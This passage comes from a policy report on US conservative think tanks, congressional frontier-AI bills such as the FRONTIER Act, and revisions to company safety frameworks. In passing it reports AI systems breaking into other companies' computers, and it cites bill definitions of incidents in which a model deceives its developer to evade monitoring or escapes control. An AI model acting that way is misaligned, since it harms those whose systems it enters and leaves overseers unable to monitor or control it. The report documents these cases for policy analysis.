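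Conservatives also use China to argue for opposite policies. Thierer cites it as a reason not to regulate American companies, while Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri cites it as a reason not to let them sell to Chinese customers. Hawley wants to "constrain their ability to leverage our own technology", and he and his allies clashed with the administration over sales of Nvidia chips. American Compass, a think tank that wants Republicans to put workers before free markets, had called for "a hard break from China" in a 2023 report of that name. In October 2026 the conservative-led group Humans First added export controls and visa restrictions to its "America First AI Policy" (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

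The best reply from supporters of chip sales is that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, scorned this argument in Mitchell's article, saying that the "Broligarchs" were trying to persuade Washington that it could give the Chinese Communist Party a whole AI ecosystem without risk.

### The case against Big Tech

The family-policy groups object to the idea that AI is a fragile industry that needs protection. Michael Toscano, who runs the technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), told Mitchell that "the fragile thing" is family life and the well-being of children. IFS wants states to keep protecting both, for example from chatbots that harm minors and from fake pornography.

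Autumn Dorsey, a Heritage researcher, tried to turn the China argument around. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, reasoned as follows:

1. The country that gets the most out of AI will be the one whose people use it.
2. China can order its people to adopt AI, but America has to persuade them. In China 83 percent see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, against 39 percent of Americans.
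3. People say they would trust AI more if laws governed it.
4. Blocking state laws without a federal replacement would therefore slow adoption and help China.

The third step of Dorsey's argument is the weakest. People's answers to a survey about hypothetical laws are poor evidence of what they would do, and Dorsey did not show that people in states with AI laws use the technology more. Her conclusion also supports federal standards at least as well as state ones, and she would accept preemption once Congress had passed standards.

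Bannon's objection is about power. He told Blaze Media that the question is "Who controls the country?", the "tech bros" or the American people. He also blames fear of losing jobs to AI for Trump's falling support among young voters. On this view, preemption is objectionable even if state laws are clumsy, because it moves a decision from officials whom voters can reach to a White House that Bannon called "basically captive" to technology billionaires.

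The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Bannon's show to denounce the 2025 moratorium as an "AI amnesty" and urge viewers to call their senators, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Davis also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks and others. Thierer told the AP that animus towards Big Tech was "the differentiating factor" in his side's defeat.

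Populists and family groups agree more easily on stopping preemption than on what should replace it. Dorsey wanted rules that would help Americans trust AI and use it. Joe Allen, a writer and frequent guest of Bannon's, told Mitchell that states should "throw sand in the gears" and impede the companies as much as possible. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) observes that the sceptics' proposals are sometimes vague, especially on jobs, where an honest programme might involve more intervention than Republicans like.

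By September 2026 the populists were also citing evidence that AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Allen, debating the investor Joe Lonsdale in Dallas, called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". The comparison is crude, but it describes a technical safety problem in terms of immigration, the right's most popular issue.

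Liability might appeal to both wings. *The Hammurabi solution to AI* (Carroll, 2026) makes a conservative case for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts would apply the rule, so Congress would not need to create a new agency. Thierer also prefers courts to regulators, but under the negligence law that governs many lawsuits, plaintiffs must prove carelessness, which is hard when nobody fully understands how a model works. Even under strict liability, a company could not pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

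### Where the institutes stand

A dash marks a subject on which the institute's cited papers and statements take no clear position.

| Institute | State preemption | Frontier testing | Liability | Child safety | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAI | Yes, with a national standard | National disclosure duties; more money for CAISI | – | National age checks; states keep general laws | – |
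| Heritage | Federal standards first (2025); warns of a patchwork (2026) | Safeguards, but no pause | – | High priority | – |
| Mercatus | – | – | Remedies after harm occurs | – | – |
| AEI | – | Criticises ad hoc licensing | Existing law | – | – |
| Cato | Yes, with a light federal standard | Federal technical expertise | Existing law | Parents decide; doubts age checks | – |
| R Street | Yes, as broad as possible | Against new mandates | Existing law | Opposes the main federal bills | – |
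| Abundance | Yes, at least temporarily | Objects to secret thresholds | – | Open to a deal | – |
| AFPI | – | Transparency without overregulation | – | – | – |
| IFS | Opposed the 2025 moratorium | – | – | Keep state protections | – |
| American Compass | – | – | – | – | Cut ties |

These institutes disagree most sharply about preemption, but several would accept it on conditions. FAI described the consensus after the moratorium's defeat as no preemption "without a corresponding national framework", which doesn't specify what the framework should contain. R Street and Cato want it to impose almost no requirements, while FAI wants it to include duties for frontier developers.

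Public opinion on the right seems closer to the sceptics' position. An IFS poll found that Trump voters opposed the 2025 moratorium by more than 20 percentage points, according to a list of objections compiled by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group. IFS itself opposed the moratorium, so the poll's wording deserves scrutiny, but a later poll that Dorsey cited had a similar result, with 57 percent of Americans opposing the addition of preemption to the defence bill and 19 percent supporting it. She also reported that 90 percent would put protecting children from chatbots ahead of advancing and subsidising the AI industry, though that figure is less informative because few people would rank subsidies above children's safety.

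### Heritage changes its tone

Heritage was one of the moratorium's most prominent conservative opponents in 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Heritage staff objecting that Congress would override state laws "with no federal safeguards to replace them". Daniel Cochrane, then a technology researcher at Heritage, told the AP that conservatives agreed on the need to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

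On June 1, 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026) named Bret Swanson director of its technology centre. He had spent ten years as a fellow at AEI, where he co-founded the technology programme. Three weeks later, in *Technology and the Human Person*, Swanson and Richards (2026) blamed hype for "panicked overreactions" in the states and warned that conflicting state laws would end America's competitive edge. They rejected calls to pause AI as incompatible with staying ahead of the country's adversaries. According to his Heritage page, Cochrane no longer works there.

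So far only the emphasis has changed. Swanson and Richards were also thankful that the federal system divides power, called threats to children the most worrying of all, and endorsed no preemption bill. They criticised the Pentagon for treating Anthropic as "a hostile supply chain risk" when it could simply have stopped working with the company. The timing suggests a new director brought a new tone, although work on the paper may have begun before he arrived. If Heritage supported preemption, the sceptics would lose their largest institution.

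### From a paper to a bill: the moratorium

A match between a paper and a bill is weak evidence of influence, because people with the same outlook often make the same proposals. The evidence is stronger if the paper came first, if both contain an unusual detail, and if the paper's author had contact with the bill's drafters. It is weaker if the same idea was available from several sources. A drafter's admission that the paper influenced the bill would be better evidence than any of this.

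The path from proposal to legislative text is clearest for the moratorium on state AI laws. Thierer (2024) proposed a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI rules when he testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on June 4, 2024. He modelled it on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain taxes on internet access and commerce for three years. On April 3, 2025, he sent the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. About five weeks later, the committee released a budget text containing a ten-year moratorium.

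Thierer wanted to restrain new rules from both federal and state regulators. The House text, reproduced in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, left federal agencies alone but barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" that limited AI, including laws already on the books. Thierer said he wrote none of the House text, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

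The Washington Times (2024) ran an opinion article that September that also compared AI preemption to the internet tax law, and Americans for Tax Reform said it had argued for the policy to the Trump administration. Still, the AP credits Thierer with proposing the moratorium first, and he presented it to the relevant committee shortly before the moratorium's text appeared. He very probably influenced the idea, but there is no sign that he influenced its wording.

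The idea of a ban also survived its defeat in the Senate. Supporters proposed a five-year ban there as a compromise, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, and a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban. Opponents have reason to doubt that a short ban would remain temporary, because the internet tax moratorium began as a three-year measure and Congress made it permanent in 2016.

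### From a paper to a bill: rules for frontier developers

The same House draft, the Great American AI Act, also resembles what FAI asked for in March 2026. FAI wanted money and authority for CAISI, and the draft would write the centre into law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft also contains the transparency requirements and whistleblower protections that FAI had found missing from the White House framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

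Here the match mostly reflects shared views. FAI itself pointed out that California and New York had already passed such measures, so the drafters could have taken them from state law. The politics had also changed between March and June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the administration's new concern about national security risks to Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. FAI may still have made the idea easier for Republicans to accept, since it had asked for these duties while supporting preemption.

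### The exemption for child safety

The family groups' objection to the moratorium had more success than most institutes' proposals do. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes a 2025 IFS statement warning that the moratorium would override state laws against pornographic deepfakes, including those of children. When Trump ordered his advisers to draft a preemption law that December, he told them not to preempt child-safety laws. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* notes that the resulting framework, released in March 2026, preserves state authority over child protection.

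The exemption is good evidence of a coalition's influence, because the White House conceded the point that had lost it votes but still opposed state rules on frontier development. FAI called the exemption "a core conservative demand". Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's groups had all objected to the moratorium, so the exemption shouldn't be credited to one institute. The bargaining continued in June 2026, when the White House met conservative advocacy groups, including the American Principles Project, to discuss its plans for youth legislation, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

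### A council that never met

Toscano's own proposal did less well. In January 2026 he called for a new body where federal agencies would work together on how technology affects families, and a new council where religious Americans could discuss AI with Michael Kratsios. He argued that Silicon Valley should not be left to answer moral questions that religious communities have studied for centuries.

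No White House council on AI and human purpose is known to exist. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, AEI eventually convened a group of mostly socially conservative thinkers on the subject because the White House had not done so. The group avoided the topic of regulation. The Super Intelligence Force has since been told to consult religious organisations, among many others, but they are not members of it.

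There was little pressure to create the proposed council. The family groups had leverage over preemption because senators needed their support to pass it, but the council proposal could lapse without their support.

### Who pays for the arguments

American charities must publish their finances but can usually withhold their donors' names, so the public record on think tank funding is incomplete. Some donors disclose whom they support. In 2019 The Guardian found Cato and the Mercatus Center on a list of groups that Google says it supports. The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded Cato and has long funded Mercatus. Both institutes opposed most regulation well before frontier AI developers existed, so AI money cannot be the origin of their views, though it may help explain how much they now publish about AI.

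Investors' money is easier to see in campaigns than in research. Mitchell reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political committee that opposes strict AI safeguards. Thierer's 2025 submission quotes the same firm on the burden that state laws place on start-ups. The firm invests in such companies, though the quotation is not evidence that it paid for the submission. Building America's Future, a pro-Trump nonprofit, bought a six-figure advertising campaign to promote a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

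AI safety advocates also have wealthy backers. Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the group launched the project in July to win over Republicans and conservatives. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for fellowships that place technology specialists in congressional offices. Conservatives who dismiss safety advocates as a front for wealthy donors, and populists who say the same of free-market scholars, can therefore both cite actual funding.

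Funding is better evidence of influence when an institute changes its position after receiving it, or stops discussing a subject that would embarrass a donor. R Street's advice on the June 2026 trade is a small piece of evidence against the simplest version of the charge that donors influence think tanks. Technology companies stood to gain some relief from state AI laws, but R Street told them to reject the trade because the child-safety bills violated its free-speech principles.

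## Proposals in Congress and what decides whether they last

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Six House members had introduced one long, detailed bill, senators had proposed several shorter ones, and a round of bipartisan Senate talks had stalled. Any proposal that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

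### What the White House asked for

The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026, following up on Trump's December 2025 order. They fill four pages and cover seven policy areas, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Preemption was the most contentious. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from

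- regulating the development of AI;
- penalising a developer when someone else uses its product to break the law;
- unduly burdening people's use of AI for lawful activities.

States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and would still control the AI that their agencies buy. PBS News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that local authorities would still decide where data centres go.

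The administration's plan offered little federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. The technology industry praised the plan because it would preempt state laws on developers' liability and would not create a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Those same features made it hard to pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reviewed the history of preemption and found that Congress has not usually overridden state laws without putting a federal rule in their place.

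Some of the requests were also hard to write into law. Lawfare, a legal publication, cites Nevada and Illinois, which have extended their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots. A licensed person may lawfully offer therapy, but a chatbot cannot get a licence in either state, so it is unclear whether these laws burden a lawful activity or just apply an old rule to a new product.

Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Two days before the White House released its plan, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a draft of the Trump America AI Act. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the draft broadly followed the president's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and would have repealed Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that anything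 like the White House plan would be "incredibly hard" to pass, even with Republicans in control. Nine months later, Congress has not passed the plan.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, two days after Trump signed the voluntary testing order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Two more members from each party joined them. A discussion draft invites comments before anyone introduces a bill.

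The draft's safety rules applied mainly to developers whose models passed a computing-power threshold and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have had to publish a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also included audits and whistleblower protections. It would have written CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law under a director chosen by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

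In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either would have much the same effect on a state legislature, which could no longer strengthen its own law.

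Safety groups objected mainly to overriding state AI laws in exchange for these federal protections. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for AI rules into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the federal protections were too weak to justify overriding the states. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

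Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft covered AI's effects on workers as well as safety, so unions had a direct stake, and its breadth gave many groups something to object to.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It keeps the rules for frontier developers but leaves out the provisions on the workforce, whistleblowers and CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the regulations. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill.

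The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
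- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Because companies must meet both financial tests, a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, no matter how capable its models are.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model, and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

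Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with Commerce, and hire an outside auditor every year. Trump's voluntary programme can miss models that developers use internally. Large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from such models at least every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule with the department.

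Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body that Commerce licenses. This verifier would judge whether a company's framework is good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company follows it. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

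There is no agreed method for weighing a model's usefulness against a small chance of mass casualties, so the bill's effect would depend largely on the methods that verifiers propose and Commerce accepts. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework for it yet. Fathom hopes for a competitive market of verifiers, but because each developer would choose its own verifier, competition could also reward lenient ones.

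The bill tries to prevent this by letting Commerce license only verifiers that are independent of the AI industry. Commerce would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be too risky, unless the verifier had already spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. However, victims of an AI disaster could hardly ever sue a verifier, because they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Verifiers' main reason to be careful would therefore be the fear of losing their licence.

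The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but its preemption would be permanent. States could not impose new disclosure, outside audit or incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws. California's training-data law would probably survive, because it does not mainly concern catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. A state might argue that the word "new" spares laws already in force, but the summary would count against that argument.

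### An emergency power with limits

The commerce secretary could suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would follow these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect. It lasts up to 45 days, and Congress receives a copy within three days.
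3. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
4. A final order, with written findings, lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making new findings.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

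Anthropic had asked for a lawful and transparent process of roughly this kind after the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June. Under the bill, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to link the reported jailbreak to a possible disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a harder case to make than the one in his letter. Anthropic would also have learned what it had to do to get the order lifted.

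The protection is much weaker at first, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one. Commerce could therefore have kept Fable offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June restrictions lasted, without having to defend the order in court except against a constitutional challenge.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid the process by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited the danger of models reaching foreign military intelligence services, which a future secretary could argue is an ordinary export problem. The Pentagon could still label a company a supply chain risk, because that label does not depend on catastrophic risk.

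### The Senate's attempts

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21 as part of a broader AI plan. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that the bill would require government testing of frontier models before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents. King & Spalding, a law firm, explained in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that developers would have to give the government access but would not need its approval. The director of the NSA would send guidance to the developer, who could ignore it.

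On September 29, the day the AI companies signed their accord with Trump, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill on mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. The Senate often uses this procedure for uncontroversial bills, and a single senator can block it. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), so there was no vote to show how many senators supported the bill. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate that week.

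A more ambitious attempt, a safety bill that senators from both parties were negotiating in early September, had already lost momentum. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected the bill as soon as the following week. It would have created a duty of care for AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models.

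OpenAI was the most supportive developer, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. The draft would have given officials power over OpenAI's own products, which makes its support meaningful, but it would also have given the company relief from state laws. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

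Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, while Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own safety bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley also promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

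### The exemption for safety cooperation

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If several developers agreed to delay a dangerous kind of model, they might be breaking the law, even if safety were their only motive. An exemption would let them discuss and carry out such agreements without fear of being sued as a cartel, but would not require them to make any.

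Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. The idea became more important in September as the debate about AI safety intensified. No enacted version is known. Large developers could use safety talks to share business plans or slow down a smaller rival, so a workable exemption would have to specify the permitted subjects and let officials see the agreements.

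### The proposals compared

A dash marks a point that the published accounts cited above leave open.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Mainly developers above a compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue | Safety frameworks, audits | Up to $1 million a day; state attorneys general can enforce | No state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft of June 4 |
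| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Reports, frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers | Federal and participating state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports; no end date | Sent to two House committees on July 23 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Models with specified capabilities | Government testing before deployment | NSA gives advice; no power to block a release | – | Announced July 21 |
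| AI Risk Management and Security Act | – | Mandatory safety reviews | – | – | Cruz blocked it on September 29 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | Duty of care | Government could block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Stalled in September |
| Antitrust exemption | AI companies cooperating on safety | None | None | – | In the defence bill earlier in 2026; no enactment known |

LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action on the bill after its first day. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) points out that four of the bill's six sponsors sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received it. Having sponsors on the committee helps a bill get a hearing, but the chair decides whether to hold one.

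### The midterms and the money

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result is not a clear mandate for regulation. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think investors were responding to the new political situation, but a fall over a few days could have other causes, and it is weak evidence of which bills will pass.

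AI companies and investors funded both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, a $100 million committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed strict safeguards, while Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, supported them. By early December, no full count had appeared of what such groups spent or how many of their candidates won. Federal committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were not due until December 3, and nonprofit groups can often keep their donors private.

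Even a complete count could mislead. Political committees tend to support candidates who are likely to win anyway, which makes their success rates look impressive. Spending may also influence Congress without changing an election result, for example if a member drops a bill to avoid hostile advertisements.

One possible example of such pressure came in June, when Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The bill she and Obernolte introduced seven weeks later preempted a narrower range of laws but removed the three-year limit. Other critics had also asked for narrower preemption, so the advertisements were probably only part of the reason.

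From January, Democrats will choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz will lose his post as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, although, like any senator, he can still object to unanimous consent. A national AI law will need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

The parties also have to settle whether states can have stronger laws than the federal standard. House plans from late November would keep such laws, which should appeal to Democrats and state attorneys general more than to developers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect that the new Congress could produce a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws, which is roughly what the House plans would do.

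### What helps a bill advance

Very few AI bills have moved far enough to show what works. The clearest success is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. On January 13, 2026, the Senate passed a related bill that would let victims sue, but it had gone no further by June, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The GUARD Act, which would protect children from harmful chatbots, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously, according to ARLnow's *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*.

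All three had sponsors from both parties, as did the FRONTIER Act and the Senate safety talks, neither of which has reached a vote. Bipartisan support is nearly a requirement in the Senate, but it does not guarantee a bill a floor vote.

Attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress must pass is less reliable than its reputation suggests. Supporters of preemption tried it twice in 2025, with the budget bill and then the defence bill, and failed both times. After the second attempt, the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in", as quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Leaders want to pass the larger bill, so they remove anything that could sink it. The method suits a small measure with few opponents, such as the antitrust exemption, better than a disputed measure that limits states' powers.

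The defence bill may become more useful to Democrats in 2027, when they will write it. To stop an AI provision in the bill, Trump would have to veto the whole bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had not repealed Section 230, and Congress overrode him.

The effect of industry support is harder to judge. Technology companies liked the White House framework, and OpenAI backed the Senate talks, but neither produced a law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, moderate state bills that resembled what developers already did passed, while the strictest failed. Companies may be better at stopping or softening a bill than at getting one passed.

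According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, Congress is most likely to regulate when supporters of regulation can make a deal with an industry that fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. Frontier developers do not yet have much to fear, because the California and New York laws are similar, though Illinois's audit requirement gives them somewhat more reason to make a deal. If the lawsuits in the administration's campaign against state laws succeed, companies will have less need to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from those laws.

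Incidents can quickly bring a subject to Congress's attention. The Senate passed its deepfake bill within weeks of a scandal over fake sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. The June draft followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, and the September talks followed reports that AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. The deepfake bill was already written and dealt with a single harm, while the September negotiators were still arguing over the scope of a much larger bill seven weeks before an election.

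The September talks failed even though they had supporters in both parties, the backing of a leading developer and a recent scare to motivate them. They lacked support from the president and his party's leaders. Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax that month, and when the companies came to the White House for the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By contrast, the Take It Down Act had both Trump's support and Cruz as a sponsor. There are too few cases to separate the causes, but the best predictor seems to be whether anyone who can block a bill objects to it.

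By that test, child safety bills have better prospects in 2027 than frontier safety bills. To pass, a frontier bill would probably need either another serious incident or a trade in which Democrats get enforceable duties and Republicans get some preemption. The FRONTIER Act contains such a trade, so it is a likely starting point.

### How a law could weaken after it passes

A statute is hard to repeal, but an administration that dislikes it can still apply it weakly. The FRONTIER Act would allow this in several ways. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who could raise the thresholds for coverage, though the regulations would have to keep covering developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The under secretary could never lower the thresholds, so if cheaper training methods produced dangerous models below them, only a new law could cover their developers.

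The most important duty, which is for very large developers to have a verifier, also depends on Commerce acting first. It would not begin until a year after Commerce had licensed a verifier with room for clients, and it would never begin if Commerce issued no licence.

State attorneys general are a partial safeguard, since those who opt in could sue a developer that the federal government ignored. But a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's case, and a weak federal settlement might end it.

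The bill sets no starting date for preemption, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, without any action by federal officials and a year before developers had to publish their federal safety frameworks. The bill could stop states from requiring outside audits even if the federal verification system never opened. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state rule in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

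## How well company safety commitments survive political change

Until Congress passes a law on frontier models, companies write most of the rules for how they train and release them, and publish these rules in safety frameworks that they can rewrite. Since Trump's return to office, Anthropic has withdrawn its best-known safety promise, while OpenAI has twice paused training and tightened its controls. Politics explains part of Anthropic's change but very little of OpenAI's.

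### Keeping a promise and leaving it unchanged

A company's clean record of meeting its safety commitments means little unless those commitments stayed the same. Anthropic, for example, has both broken and changed the same rule. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required new tests of its models every three months. In the change log on its website, Anthropic (2026) admits finishing one round three days late, a minor breach. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. The same delay would no longer break the rule.

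Companies often present a change to a safety commitment as a clarification. If the new wording allows something the old wording prohibited, the company has weakened its commitment, even if it had good reasons.

In May 2025 Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to its "ASL-3" security standard, which protects the weights of more dangerous models from theft. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service, from the threats it had to protect against, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. This weakened the standard, because defences that a skilled rogue employee could beat would now meet it. Anthropic put the standard into effect eight days after the revision.

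An edit in April 2026 was closer to a real clarification. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and it now specified that it meant how fast models improve, not how productive its researchers are. Researchers could become twice as productive well before models improve twice as fast, so the edit ruled out a stricter reading of the threshold, though there is no sign that Anthropic had ever used that reading.

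### What the five frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly build reporting requirements on these documents. The frameworks differ most in what happens when a model crosses a danger threshold:

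- Anthropic promises certain protections whatever its rivals do, a public roadmap of safety goals, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It does not promise to stop.
- OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level it must have such safeguards during development too, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.
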